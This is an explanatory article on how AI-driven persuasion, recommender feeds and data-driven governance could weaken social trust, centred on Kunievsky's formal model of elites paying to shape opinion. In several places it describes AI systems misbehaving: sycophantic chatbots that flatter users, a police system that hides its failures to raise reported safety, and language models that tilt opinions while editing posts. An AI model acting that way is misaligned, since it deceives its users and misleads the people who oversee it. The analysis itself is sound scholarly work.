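# How AI-driven governance and social engineering could erode social cohesion and trust

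## Social cohesion, trust and the three ways AI might weaken them

Social cohesion is the trust, shared belonging and willingness to cooperate among the members of a society. Sociologists have studied it since the nineteenth century, and many governments now treat it as a policy goal. In recent years some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that AI could weaken it. They have in mind language models that write political messages or talk with citizens, recommender systems that choose what appears in a social media feed, and predictive models that help officials decide who gets a benefit. In each case somebody sets a goal and software searches for whatever serves it best. Cohesion is seldom the goal, so it may suffer as a side effect, and a leader who gains from a divided public may even want to weaken it.

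### What holds a society together

Some definitions of social cohesion include almost everything good about a society. Jenson (2019) notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) included well-being, the fight against exclusion and the chance of upward mobility alongside trust and belonging. Such a wide definition makes it hard to ask whether inequality damages cohesion, because equality is already part of the definition. For that reason, Leininger, Burchi and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cohesion*, left out well-being and inequality and kept trust, an inclusive identity and cooperation for the common good. Burchi, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) published this definition in the journal article *Social Cohesion*.

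Social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, are trustworthy. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as parliament, the courts and the civil service. Leininger and colleagues distinguish institutional trust from approval of whoever holds office. A voter can despise the president and still expect a fair hearing in court. They leave out trust in one's own family or ethnic group, because a society can have plenty of it and still have little cohesion if its groups distrust each other.

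For Leininger and colleagues, belonging must leave room for several identities at once. They cite research from Sudan in which a coercive emphasis on national identity alienated smaller groups and raised tension. Cooperation means accepting a burden for others' benefit, such as wearing a mask to protect strangers. Many definitions count willingness to cooperate, but Leininger and colleagues require actual cooperation, because a society in which everyone is willing and nobody cooperates is not cohesive. This matters for interpreting experiments, which often record only what people say they would do.

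Social cohesion does not require people to be alike. *Social Cohesion* (2022) summarises the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's distinction between two kinds of solidarity. "Mechanical" solidarity rests on common beliefs and experiences. In the "organic" solidarity of modern societies, people who differ depend on one another's work and share rules for dealing with each other.

### Disagreement and dislike

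Issue polarisation is how far people's opinions on policy are divided. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side. Suppose two countries each hold a referendum on nuclear power. In the first, nearly everybody has a strong view, half for and half against, but the losers abide by the result and go on hiring, marrying and believing people from the winning side. In the second, most voters are close to the middle, but each camp thinks the other cheats, and the losers refuse to abide by the result. The first country has more issue polarisation but also more cohesion. Giovanola (2026) argues in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* that democracies need disagreement, but also citizens who regard one another as legitimate partners in an argument.

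The two kinds of polarisation can move in opposite directions. Levendusky and Malhotra (2017), in *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, found that news coverage of a divided electorate led Americans to moderate their own positions but dislike the other party more. Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, start from a growing body of work in which strong partisans are not inevitably hostile to the other side. Still, the two kinds of polarisation are connected. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), reviewing the American research in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, cite experiments in which people felt more hostile to a candidate whose views seemed more extreme.

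Dislike also spreads beyond politics. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose between two school-leavers for a scholarship. About 80% of Democrats and of Republicans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the applicant from the other party had clearly better grades, participants chose that applicant at most 30% of the time. Affective polarisation varies widely between countries. In a ten-country European survey, MIDEM (2023), a research centre in Dresden, found the most in Italy and the least in the Netherlands and Czechia.

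### Measures and effect sizes

The oldest measure of social trust is a single survey question, which asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. A country's score is the percentage who choose the first answer. Other surveys ask people to rate their trust in strangers or in a named institution from 0 (no trust at all) to 10. Analysts then report either the average or the share of people above the midpoint, who are counted as trusting. If many people move from 5 to 6, the average barely rises but the share counted as trusting jumps.

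The Afrobarometer surveys measure belonging with a question that has five possible answers, from feeling only a member of the nation to feeling only a member of one's ethnic group. Researchers can observe cooperation more directly in economic games, where a player decides how much real money to give a stranger. If players give less to a supporter of the other party, the difference measures partisan bias.

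The standard measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own. In the American National Election Study, the gap grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to 41 in 2016, according to Iyengar and colleagues, mainly because ratings of the other party fell. *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (Good Authority, 2025) extends the series to 2024, reporting that the average rating of the other party in live interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 26.

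There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The early surveys asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", while the later ones asked about the parties, which may lead people to think of politicians and activists rather than their neighbours. People who fill in the survey alone also give ratings 6 to 8 degrees lower than people interviewed face to face. And Good Authority points out that a rating of 26 indicates cool feelings rather than hatred.

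Experimenters report their effects in percentage points or in standard deviations (SDs). If the share of people who trust the courts goes from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms. The SD measures how widely answers vary, and dividing an effect by it allows comparisons between different scales. If ratings of the other party have an SD of 25 degrees, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 degrees. If those ratings also follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. On a yes-or-no question that splits people roughly in half, 0.1 SD is about 5 percentage points.

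Whether 2.5 degrees is a lot depends on how long it lasts. The American decline of 22 degrees took 46 years, or about half a degree a year, so a lasting change of 2.5 degrees would equal about five years of that decline. Experimenters who question people a few minutes after showing them a message cannot tell whether any of the change will last until the following week.

### Three routes

Political optimisation is the use of AI to find and deliver whatever messages or positions best serve a political actor's goal. A month before an election, for example, a party's staff might ask a language model for five thousand versions of an appeal about immigration, send each version to a small group of voters, and have the model write new variants of the ones that bring in the most donations. If anger at the other side raises more money, this process will produce angrier messages even if nobody on the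 staff wants to inflame voters. Giovanola adds that such targeting exploits the fact that voters ordinarily have little time to check what they read. Nadav Kunievsky has built a formal model of leaders who can pay to change public opinion in this way.

In evidence-based governance, officials choose and adjust policies based on measured outcomes, using AI to measure, predict or decide. A ministry might use a model to estimate each benefit claimant's chance of finding work within six months, pay less to those with good prospects, and adjust the formula as employment figures change. This could well put more people in work. But a claimant who loses money because similar people usually find jobs has broken no rule and has no accusation to contest, and may stop accepting the ministry's right to decide. Political scientists call this acceptance legitimacy, and it can survive decisions that people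 dislike.

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) warn in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that AI may help a society pursue what it can measure at the expense of what it values. In their example, a police force uses AI to make communities safer and later finds that the system has raised only the reported sense of safety, by reducing complaints and hiding information about failures.

A government or company can also try to change what people want. Value-based social engineering means deliberately shaping what a population values, or how it behaves, according to a chosen set of values. For example, the developer of a popular chatbot might tune its answers to favour thrift or national unity whenever users ask about work, family or religion. Each answer may be helpful, and the slant too slight for any one user to notice. The aim may even be social cohesion, though the Sudanese case suggests that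 pressing one identity on everybody can weaken it. A chatbot with no such tuning may still harden users' existing views if it is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users or flatter them. A 2026 framework by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues lists both the narrowing and the hardening of beliefs among its seven failure modes.

In practice the routes overlap. A government that tunes a chatbot to promote unity before an election is pursuing both votes and values.

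### How the worry took shape

A six-part series of essays published in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, was an early attempt to put AI and social cohesion at the centre of a theory of collapse. Its author, who reported having worked for both search and social media companies, built the argument on a contrast between search engines, which do well when users find what they want and leave, and social media feeds, which do well when users stay. Companies tune feeds by A/B testing, showing different versions to different users and keeping whichever scores better. The author held that a feed tuned for time and attention will favour "wedge issues", the disputes that split a population most sharply.

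The essays then predicted that governments would adopt the same methods within ten years, to prevent unrest or to turn citizens against the regime's enemies. On this view, even without an AI persuasive enough to convert anybody, a government could make people with reasonable objections believe they were alone, by making some topics more prominent and others less so, or by having bots attack anyone who complained.

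Much of this was assertion. The author gave no data for the claim that Twitter ran an algorithm specifically to find wedge issues, or for the suggestion that security agencies would use AI to radicalise people in order to arrest them. The author put the chance that Western civilisation would collapse at 31% by 2033 and 92% by 2070 if nobody made AI safer, but based these figures on a reading of fallen empires and current trends, with no worked calculation. The author cited real statistics, such as the fall in American life expectancy to 2021, but did not show that feeds had caused any of it. The author also conceded that social cohesion had no formal definition, which makes the central claim hard to test.

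Two academic papers from 2022 made a more modest case. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treated lost trust as a "risk factor", a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle without being one itself. They hypothesised that recommender systems polarise the public, which leads elected representatives to refuse compromise and prevents laws against serious dangers from passing. Disinformation could also erode trust in public bodies, so that fewer people follow advice on quarantine or vaccination in the next pandemic. They set aside the ways AI might help. Whittlestone and Clarke argued similarly, but added that people who know how easily others can fake or target information may stop trusting any source. They also discussed benefits, such as tools that help groups find terms on which to cooperate.

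The first link in the chain, the claim that social media feeds polarise people, is the weakest. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described this effect as well documented, but Whittlestone and Clarke noted that other researchers dispute it and that the companies hold the data needed to settle the question. The evidence Iyengar and colleagues had reviewed three years earlier was mixed. One study found that internet access raised affective polarisation slightly, and another found that polarisation had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet. Eurofound's *Social cohesion and inclusive participation in a polarised Europe* (2025) examined twenty years of European survey data and identified economic instability as the main driver of political polarisation. It found that social media played a decisive part in one narrower change, the fall in support for Ukraine.

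### When distrust is warranted

Losing trust does damage only where the trust was deserved, though all these writers count lost trust as damage. If the ministry's benefit model wrongly cuts off thousands of people, distrust will lead some claimants to appeal, while those who trust the model will go without money. Distrust between supporters of opposing parties may also be warranted. Good Authority argues that the American parties have for years offered increasingly different visions of the country and that citizens have noticed, so cooler feelings towards the other side are understandable and even rational.

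A better test than the level of trust is whether people trust an institution more when it is honest and competent, and less when it is not. AI could break that link by producing too little trust or too much. Convincing fakes let a politician dismiss a genuine recording as a fabrication, an advantage that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss as the "liar's dividend". People who then disbelieve everything, including true recordings, show unwarranted distrust. The police system that hides its own failures would look successful in an opinion poll, but the trust it produces is unwarranted.

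A poll alone cannot show whether a fall from 6 to 5 on a trust scale is bad news. That takes evidence of how the institution behaved, such as its error rates, audits or court rulings against it, or an experiment that varies how well a system performs and checks whether trust changes with it. Citizens need such evidence too, which is one reason to favour decision procedures that are open to scrutiny, revision and appeal. Whittlestone and Clarke take these conditions for legitimacy from work on public health ethics. Without such evidence, people who have good reason to distrust the benefits ministry may also distrust a health agency that has done nothing to deserve it, and ignore its advice in the next epidemic.

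## A formal model of leaders who use AI to shape opinion

Unlike a campaign optimising its messages for next month's vote, a government that expects to stay in office has to consider that the opinions it shapes this year will still be there next year, when it may want something different. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what distribution of opinion such a government would choose as AI makes persuasion cheaper. In the model, a government with no serious rival gains from a public that is close to evenly split. Where two rivals take turns in power, each may prefer a more united public, but only while persuasion stays fairly expensive. These mathematical results show what leaders would gain under certain assumptions, not what any leader has done.

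### The set-up

Kunievsky calls the people in power an elite. In each period, the elite faces a choice between two policies, 1 and 0. Policy 1 might be to keep a tariff on imported steel, and policy 0 to scrap it. The share of the public that supports policy 1 is *p*. The tariff stays if *p* is above one half and is scrapped if *p* is below. At exactly one half, the elite can choose, since it would need to win over only a handful of people.

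The elite's own preference can change, for example because of a trade war or a steel shortage. At the start of each period, the elite learns which policy it now wants. It wants policy 1 with probability π and policy 0 otherwise. It gains a benefit *H* if it gets the policy it wants and nothing if it does not. The mathematics is the same whether the elite wants the policy for the country's good or to enrich itself.

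Before the policy takes effect, the elite can pay to move public support to a different level. The cost *c* depends only on how far support moves, not on the direction. It is also convex, so moving opinion twice as far costs more than twice as much. Kunievsky's reason is that changing the minds of a small group is much easier than changing those of a whole society. For the numerical results, Kunievsky uses *c(x) = kx²*, where *x* is the share of the public that has to change sides and *k* is the price of persuasion. After that, opinion stays where it is until somebody pays to move it again.

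The model represents AI mainly as a fall in *k*. Kunievsky cites experiments in which language models changed people's political views, but does not use them to estimate how far *k* has fallen.

### One elite without a rival

The final period is the easiest to solve because the elite has no later periods to consider. If most people already support the policy it wants, it leaves opinion unchanged. If they do not, its least costly option is to raise support to exactly 50%, since going further would cost more and gain nothing. The elite does this if the cost is less than *H*.

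Suppose a policy is worth *H* = 1 to the elite and 75% of the public opposes it. To reduce opposition to 50%, the elite must change the minds of a quarter of the public, at a cost of *k* × 0.25². When *k* = 25, the cost is 1.56, which is more than the policy is worth, so the elite does nothing. When *k* = 4, the cost is only 0.25, so the elite acts. The largest shift in opinion worth its cost is √(*H/k*), which Kunievsky writes as Δ. This is 20 percentage points when *k* = 25 and 50 points when *k* = 4. Opposition above 70% is therefore enough to stop the elite when *k* = 25, but even unanimous opposition is only just enough when *k* = 4.

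Now suppose there is an earlier period in which the elite wants the tariff, 60% of the public supports it, and *k* = 25. The elite already has a majority, so it doesn't need to spend anything to get the tariff this period. But suppose there is also an even chance that it will want to scrap the tariff next period. It would then have to move 10% of the public, at a cost of 0.25. If the elite counts next period's costs at 90% of their value (a discount factor, β, of 0.9), the expected cost today is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.11.

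The elite can reduce that bill by making part of the move now, because with a convex cost two short moves are cheaper than one long one. It chooses a new level of support *q* to minimise the cost of moving now plus the expected cost of moving later:

*k(p − q)² + β(1 − π)k(q − ½)²*

The best *q* here is about 57%, and the total cost falls from 0.11 to 0.08. So the elite bears the cost of turning 3% of the public against a policy it is carrying out, in case it changes its mind.

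Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull" and proves that a single elite, whatever the starting point, either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. The same result holds when the model has no final period, and once opinion reaches 50% the elite keeps it there. An elite that faces near-unanimity and high persuasion costs may still never act.

Kunievsky also argues that cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards the middle, but the formal proof only compares a high and a low cost of moving opinion today, holding the value of the future fixed. An AI system that makes persuasion cheap today will presumably keep it cheap tomorrow, which reduces the need to prepare. In the tariff example the two effects cancel exactly because *k* multiplies both terms, so the elite aims for 57% whether *k* is 25 or 4.

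The numerical results are better evidence for the speed-up because they model a permanent fall in price. At a high price, the elite leaves most distributions of opinion alone and intervenes only where the public is already divided. At lower prices, it intervenes from a much wider range of starting points, and often moves opinion straight to an even split when the majority opposes it. Higher stakes and a more patient elite have a similar effect.

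AI might also help governments forecast which policies they will want, which Kunievsky represents by moving π away from one half. A government that will probably want the same policy next year has less reason to try to change public opinion. But a government that needs the tariff only for a brief emergency, and expects to want free trade again soon, has more reason to start eroding support for the tariff while it is still in force.

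The even split matters only because a simple majority decides. If keeping the tariff required the support of two-thirds of the public, leaders would, by the same reasoning, push support towards 67%, where the public is less divided.

### Two rivals who take turns

Kunievsky then adds a second elite. Elite A governs in odd periods and elite B in even ones, and they always want opposite policies. Only the elite in power can move opinion.

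If the public is close to evenly split when A leaves office, B can tip it the other way at little cost. If the majority against B is large enough, tipping it would cost more than *H*, so B will not do it. The smallest safe majority lies at a distance Δ = √(*H/k*) from an even split, so A can protect a policy by pushing support up to ½ + Δ, or protect the opposite policy by pushing support down to ½ − Δ. Kunievsky calls these "semi-lock" positions. When *k* = 25, they are at 70% and 30%. If A's preference later changes, the lock will leave A stuck with a policy it no longer wants.

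Suppose again that 60% of the public supports the tariff, that A wants it too, and that *H*, β and π are as before. If each elite has one period, A has four options worth considering, with the following values to A.

| A's choice | Value when *k* = 25 | Value when *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave support at 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Move it to 50% | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Lock the tariff in | 1.20 (at 70%) | 0.81 (at 100%) |
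| Lock the tariff out | −1.80 (at 30%) | −0.99 (at 0%) |

At the higher price, A spends 0.25 to raise support from 60% to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.45 next period. An elite with no rival would instead lower support from 60% to 57%. At the lower price, locking in the tariff requires unanimous support, which would cost A 0.64, so A does not try to change opinion. Half the time B will then want to scrap the tariff, and it can bring the public to an even split at a cost of 0.04. If *k* falls below 4, no level of support can lock in the tariff, because B could profitably overturn even a unanimous public.

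Cheaper persuasion can therefore lead A either to build larger majorities or to stop building them. As *k* falls from 25, the lock point rises, and A needs a larger majority to be safe. In this example, A keeps building larger majorities until *k* reaches about 11 and the lock point about 80%. Below that value of *k*, the lock costs more than it is worth, and A stops building majorities.

Kunievsky had to use a computer to study the long run, solving the game for 600 periods. When persuasion is expensive, neither elite acts across wide ranges of opinion, and a fairly united public can stay united. When it is cheap, neither elite can deter the other, and opinion converges on an even split. In between, with *k* = 10 and both policies equally likely to be wanted, the elite in power tends to push for agreement when the majority is on its side and for division when it is not. Greater patience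 strengthens both tendencies, while higher stakes generally favour division. Kunievsky therefore makes a firm prediction only for countries with a single dominant elite.

In these solutions, each elite considers only current opinion and its current preference. This excludes bargains between two parties in which each refrains from manipulating the public as long as the other does too. Such a bargain might be hard to keep, but the calculations cannot show whether it would last.

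### An even split is not hostility

Kunievsky measures polarisation as closeness to an even split on one question. By this measure, the more cohesive country in the nuclear power example is as polarised as a country can be. Kunievsky explicitly distinguishes this from affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust between opposing groups. The mathematics still holds, but it doesn't follow that leaders who gain from division also gain from distrust.

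An elite without a rival might prefer to avoid hostility, because it wants voters it can easily win over in either direction, and people who despise the other camp are probably harder to move. Its ideal public would be evenly split and not very attached to either side. An elite trying to lock in a majority has reason to want hostility, since supporters who distrust the other side will be harder for its rival to win back. If hostility does make people harder to persuade, the semi-lock is the greater danger to cohesion, even though it is the less polarised outcome in Kunievsky's terms.

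Kunievsky's measure also covers a single question at a time, so it gives the same score however disagreements on different questions combine. If a public splits evenly on both tariffs and abortion, the same two groups may oppose each other both times, which makes two hostile camps more likely. Or the groups may overlap, so that most people agree on one issue with some of those they oppose on the other.

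### A public that pushes back

Nobody in Kunievsky's model notices the persuasion, resists it or punishes the elite for it. Modellers of propaganda often make this assumption for convenience. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), which models a regime and an opposition that both distort what citizens learn about the regime's strength, also assumes that citizens take their information at face value. Suspicious citizens would be harder to model because their beliefs about how each side chose its propaganda would depend on the solution to the whole game. The assumption is also partly realistic, since people who face many conflicting stories may lack the time or the will to assess each one.

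Governments have long used schools to shape what citizens believe, so the history of schooling is a useful check on the model. Fouka and Reich (2024), in *Nation Building and AI*, review cases in which such efforts worked. New Chinese textbooks, introduced province by province between 2004 and 2010, left students at Peking University with more trust in government officials and more doubts about free markets. But after some American states banned German from schools following the First World War, the affected children of German immigrants became more likely to marry within their own group and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. In Hong Kong, protests in 2012 led the government to shelve a new course in "Moral and National Education". According to Fouka and Reich, backlash is more likely when a group has a strong identity or wants something far from what the state is teaching,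 and less likely when conforming brings rewards such as a government job.

How much of Kunievsky's argument holds depends on how people resist persuasion. If they only become harder to persuade, *k* is higher. A lone elite then intervenes less often, but when it does, it still moves opinion towards the middle. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that this kind of resistance may be fairly easy to build. If people react as the German-American families did, moving opinion is no longer equally hard in both directions, and a push towards the middle may drive opinion away from it. The polarisation pull then fails. If voters throw out governments they catch manipulating them, an elite must weigh *H* against losing office, and doing nothing becomes the better choice in many more situations.

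Fouka and Reich's cases are also difficult for the model to explain. Governments used schools to make people more alike by teaching them a common language and history, whereas a lone elite in Kunievsky's model never has a reason to increase agreement. Some of these governments may have been locking in a regime against later rivals. A shared identity may also have mattered more to them than agreement on any one policy, because citizens who identify with the nation may be readier to fight for it. Kunievsky's *H* omits that benefit. It also omits the harm that polarisation does to cohesion, so even a well-meaning elite in the model will divide the public more than is good for it. Fouka and Reich expect AI to make nation building more effective, for instance by adapting lessons to each pupil.

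### Influence that fades or meets an answer

The polarisation pull also depends on changes in opinion lasting. If the effect of a campaign wears off within weeks, paying now to prepare for next year is a waste of money. A lone elite would still buy a majority whenever it needed one, but it would have no reason to weaken support for a policy it currently wants. A semi-lock would not last until the rival took office. The argument therefore depends as much on how long the effects of AI persuasion last as on how large they are.

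Kunievsky assumes that only the ruling elite can move opinion, which simplifies the idea that it has far more influence than the opposition. That may fit a country where the government controls the main media. Where the opposition has similar tools, it can respond immediately. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* models the regime's propaganda and the opposition's as pushing a citizen's information in opposite directions, so equal efforts cancel out. Cheaper persuasion could then mean more messages from both sides and little change in opinion. This would weaken both of Kunievsky's main results. The elite could not count on keeping the public evenly split, and if it built a 70% majority, the opposition might erode it before the handover. A test of the model should therefore include whether parties spend similar amounts on AI campaigning.

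### Models in which nobody plans to divide the public

In other formal models, AI polarises opinion without any leader wanting it to. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues summarise two such models, both by Acemoglu and colleagues, in *Introduction*, which opens a volume on AI and political economy. In the first, personalised social media feeds polarise voters. In the second, two parties use AI to write and target advertisements, and some voters naively believe false ones. The parties respond to a polarised electorate by choosing more polarising policies. This is nearly the opposite of Kunievsky's account, in which competition can give an elite a reason to unite the public. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem in Acemoglu and colleagues' models, but rules that require more varied feeds or weaker targeting could reduce it.

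Chatbots that give political advice could have a similar effect. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI adviser that has more information than its user and whose objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake flattery for information, and their factual beliefs diverge along political lines. Even users who expect the tilt, and can correct for it, learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. The distortion is smallest for people whose beliefs already match their political preferences, and largest for those who would like one thing to be true but suspect another.

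*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Two users start with opposite beliefs about an unknown quantity, and an AI system with some evidence about it slants its message towards what each user already believes. Users who underestimate the slant end up further apart than users who judge it correctly. In both models, as in Kunievsky's, the harm depends on naivety, but the public's own wishes determine the direction of the influence.

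AI systems may also drift apart politically. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral" in which people choose a chatbot partly by their politics, each company trains its chatbot on feedback from its own users, and the resulting differences attract still more one-sided audiences. They trained two copies of the same language model on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. When the researchers added this learning to a simulation of users choosing between models, the models attracted different audiences and moved further apart.

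The 90% audiences were a deliberate stress test, and real chatbots have more mixed audiences. Some of the differences may also have come from chance in training, although in every run the copies differed on average in the expected political direction. In a smaller test with one type of model, training both copies on feedback from the whole population cut the share of differing answers from 32% to 4%. A company could adopt this remedy even if politicians' goals stayed the same.

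In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) study AI that edits what people write to each other. They asked nine language models to draft or polish social media posts on contested topics while keeping the original meaning. They found that the models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. They then built a model of a social network in which each person repeatedly averages their own starting opinion with their neighbours' opinions as rewritten by the AI. Unlike models that predict division, this network model has the AI act as an "invisible neighbor" of everyone at once, always pulling opinions towards the position it treats as neutral.

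Small edits can add up in such a network. Suppose everybody starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and gives that starting opinion a weight of 0.2. Suppose also that the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55, but by the time opinions settle, everyone is at 0.64. Shifting opinions in one direction may bring a society closer to agreement or further from it, depending on where it began.

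However, someone has to choose the AI's instructions, and a leader who does so can shape opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X, formerly Twitter, that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline that X had given it. If rewording one guideline can tilt what millions of people read, whoever controls the wording has a very low *k*, unlike a rival without its own platform.

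## Arguments about government by evidence and the engineering of values

In Kunievsky's model, leaders must win over a majority to get the policy they want. But many officials, such as those who set the rules of a benefits system or write a school curriculum, seldom need to persuade the public first, and AI gives them new ways to fine-tune these rules and curricula. Some critics argue that these officials can settle disputes about values by choosing what to measure, without citizens noticing that there was anything to dispute. Others argue that a government that tries to change people's values will look partisan to everyone who liked the old ones. Both arguments are much older than AI, and the case for them is mostly philosophical.

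### What a metric decides

A minister can learn from a careful trial that a job-training scheme raised employment and reduced the time parents spend with their children, but not which of these effects matters more. Ranking them is a value judgement, and so is measuring only employment.

A hypothetical ministry pays benefits to 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are cheating. A model gives every claim a risk score, and the ministry suspends payment on claims that score above a threshold while investigators check them. The invented figures below show how two thresholds might compare.

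| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims suspended | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cheats caught | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Honest claimants suspended | 4,000 | 13,500 |
| Honest claimants paid on time | 96% | 86% |

If the ministry scores the system on fraud detected, the loose threshold is 50% better. If it scores the system on honest claimants paid on time, the strict one is better. Moving from strict to loose means suspending 19 more honest people for each extra cheat caught. People who accept every figure in the table may still disagree about whether that is worth it, because some care more about protecting public money and others about making sure nobody goes hungry by mistake. A parliament could debate and vote on this question. But if an official writes "fraud detected" into the software contract, the official has decided it, and the decision looks like a technical detail. In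 *Public policymaking*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British poverty charity, MacQuillan warns that "data-driven" policy seems objective while replacing real policymaking with "a distorted form of technical action".

Metrics also tend to get worse once people have a stake in them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when a government relies on it for control. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more weight a number carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. In the benefits ministry, investigators who need a higher score can record honest mistakes on a form as fraud, so detected fraud rises while actual fraud stays the same. A simpler form that left less room for cheating would make the score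 fall, so nobody has a reason to design one. The score can also distort the caseworkers' work, because claimants who learn that caseworkers are looking for cheats may stop asking them for help.

Software can go wrong in a similar way even when nobody games it. Suppose investigators used to record a case as fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer a letter. A model trained on their records will give high scores to people who tend not to answer letters, such as those who read poorly or move often. In *Algorithmic regulation*, the legal scholar Yeung describes systems that continually collect data and adjust their own operations to reach a preset goal. Such a system can correct many of its errors, but not a badly chosen goal. The better it gets at finding "fraud" as the records define it, the further it may move from what the ministry wanted.

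On the other hand, the ministry had to trade off catching cheats against suspending honest claimants long before it had any software. Caseworkers who go by instinct also suspend honest people, and often nobody counts how many. A formal threshold expresses the trade-off as a number that a parliament could set and an auditor could check. So the objection is much weaker against a ministry that publishes its threshold and error rates than against one that keeps them secret. MacQuillan would not accept this compromise, and wants governments to depend less on large-scale computing and to involve the people affected as much as possible. The essay asserts that listening to those people would have prevented the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals. That is plausible, but a ministry could consult claimants and still use a model.

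### Whether good results can replace consent

A defender of evidence-based governance might reply that people mostly care about results, and that few claimants will ask who chose the metric if they receive the right money on time. Political scientists have debated this for decades, often focusing on the European Union (EU) because its institutions make many decisions at some distance from voters.

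Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that legitimacy gets people to comply with policies that go against their interests or convictions, even when they could easily avoid punishment. Without it, Scharpf argues, a government must either be ineffective or run a police state. Scharpf distinguishes "input" legitimacy, which comes from participation and government's response to what citizens say they want, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve problems citizens share.

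Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results. The process should be competent, transparent, accountable and open to the groups it affects. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report that scholars often assume good results can make up for little participation, or the reverse. Bad procedure can discredit both, though good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. If Schmidt is right, a benefits system with excellent results will still lose legitimacy once claimants learn that it is biased or that nobody can explain its decisions.

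Scharpf is more doubtful, and holds that strength in one dimension cannot fully make up for weakness in another. How much it can make up for seems to depend on what is at stake. Scharpf suggests that for most of the EU's history, few people questioned its right to decide because its policies did not seem to affect interests that voters cared much about. That changed as it moved into areas such as employment, social policy and security. A city can probably rely on results alone when it uses AI to time its traffic lights, but a ministry cannot when it uses AI to stop somebody's income. A government that has succeeded for years with the first kind of system may not expect the trouble it meets with the second.

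Legitimacy matters most to people who lose from a decision, and a system's good average results give a suspended claimant little reason to accept the decision. People also have to agree on which outcomes count before they can say whether a policy worked, and that was the original dispute. Schmidt's definition partly recognises this, since it requires policies to fit citizens' values as well as to be effective.

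Independent central banks, which unelected experts run using data, are a weaker counterexample than they may seem. As Scharpf points out, legislation usually sets their purpose, and an ordinary majority can change it or take away their independence. (The European Central Bank is harder to overrule, because every member state would have to ratify a treaty change.) A parliament could treat an AI system the same way, by setting its goal in law and keeping the power to switch it off. That would answer the complaint about hidden values fairly well, as long as officials could still run the service without the AI system.

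Better services can still earn trust. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, suggest that AI could help policymakers make better use of data and give citizens accurate information about their rights. If a ministry makes fewer mistakes and people trust it more as a result, that trust is warranted. But a government cannot rely on results alone when they get worse. In a recession, it needs people to accept its decisions for some other reason, such as having had a say in them or being able to appeal. Schmidt offers a standard for judging governments but does not measure how legitimate citizens find them, so how far this applies to real citizens is an empirical question.

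### Blueprints and small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known distinction between acceptable and dangerous social engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A "piecemeal" engineer picks an urgent evil, such as unemployment, tries a limited reform, compares the result with what was expected, and corrects mistakes. A "utopian" engineer tries to rebuild everything to match a blueprint of the ideal society. Popper's first main objection to the utopian approach was that when a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. His second was that because people cannot settle by argument which society is ideal, the planners end up suppressing those who disagree, including those whose complaints would have shown that the plan was failing.

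In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that planners who want to mould people to fit a new society make it impossible to test whether that society is any good, because they can take every complaint as a sign that the person complaining needs more moulding. A government has the same problem if it tunes a chatbot to promote national unity and then cites a poll showing that people value unity. The poll shows that the tuning worked, but not whether it was a good idea.

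AI also blurs Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian social engineering. A ministry could adjust a chatbot through thousands of small, measured, reversible tests, as a piecemeal engineer would, and still be following a utopian blueprint if the tests all aimed at one picture of the good citizen. Popper considered piecemeal reform safe because people could complain about the results and have the policy changed. Tests scored only on whether people's values changed do not take such complaints into account.

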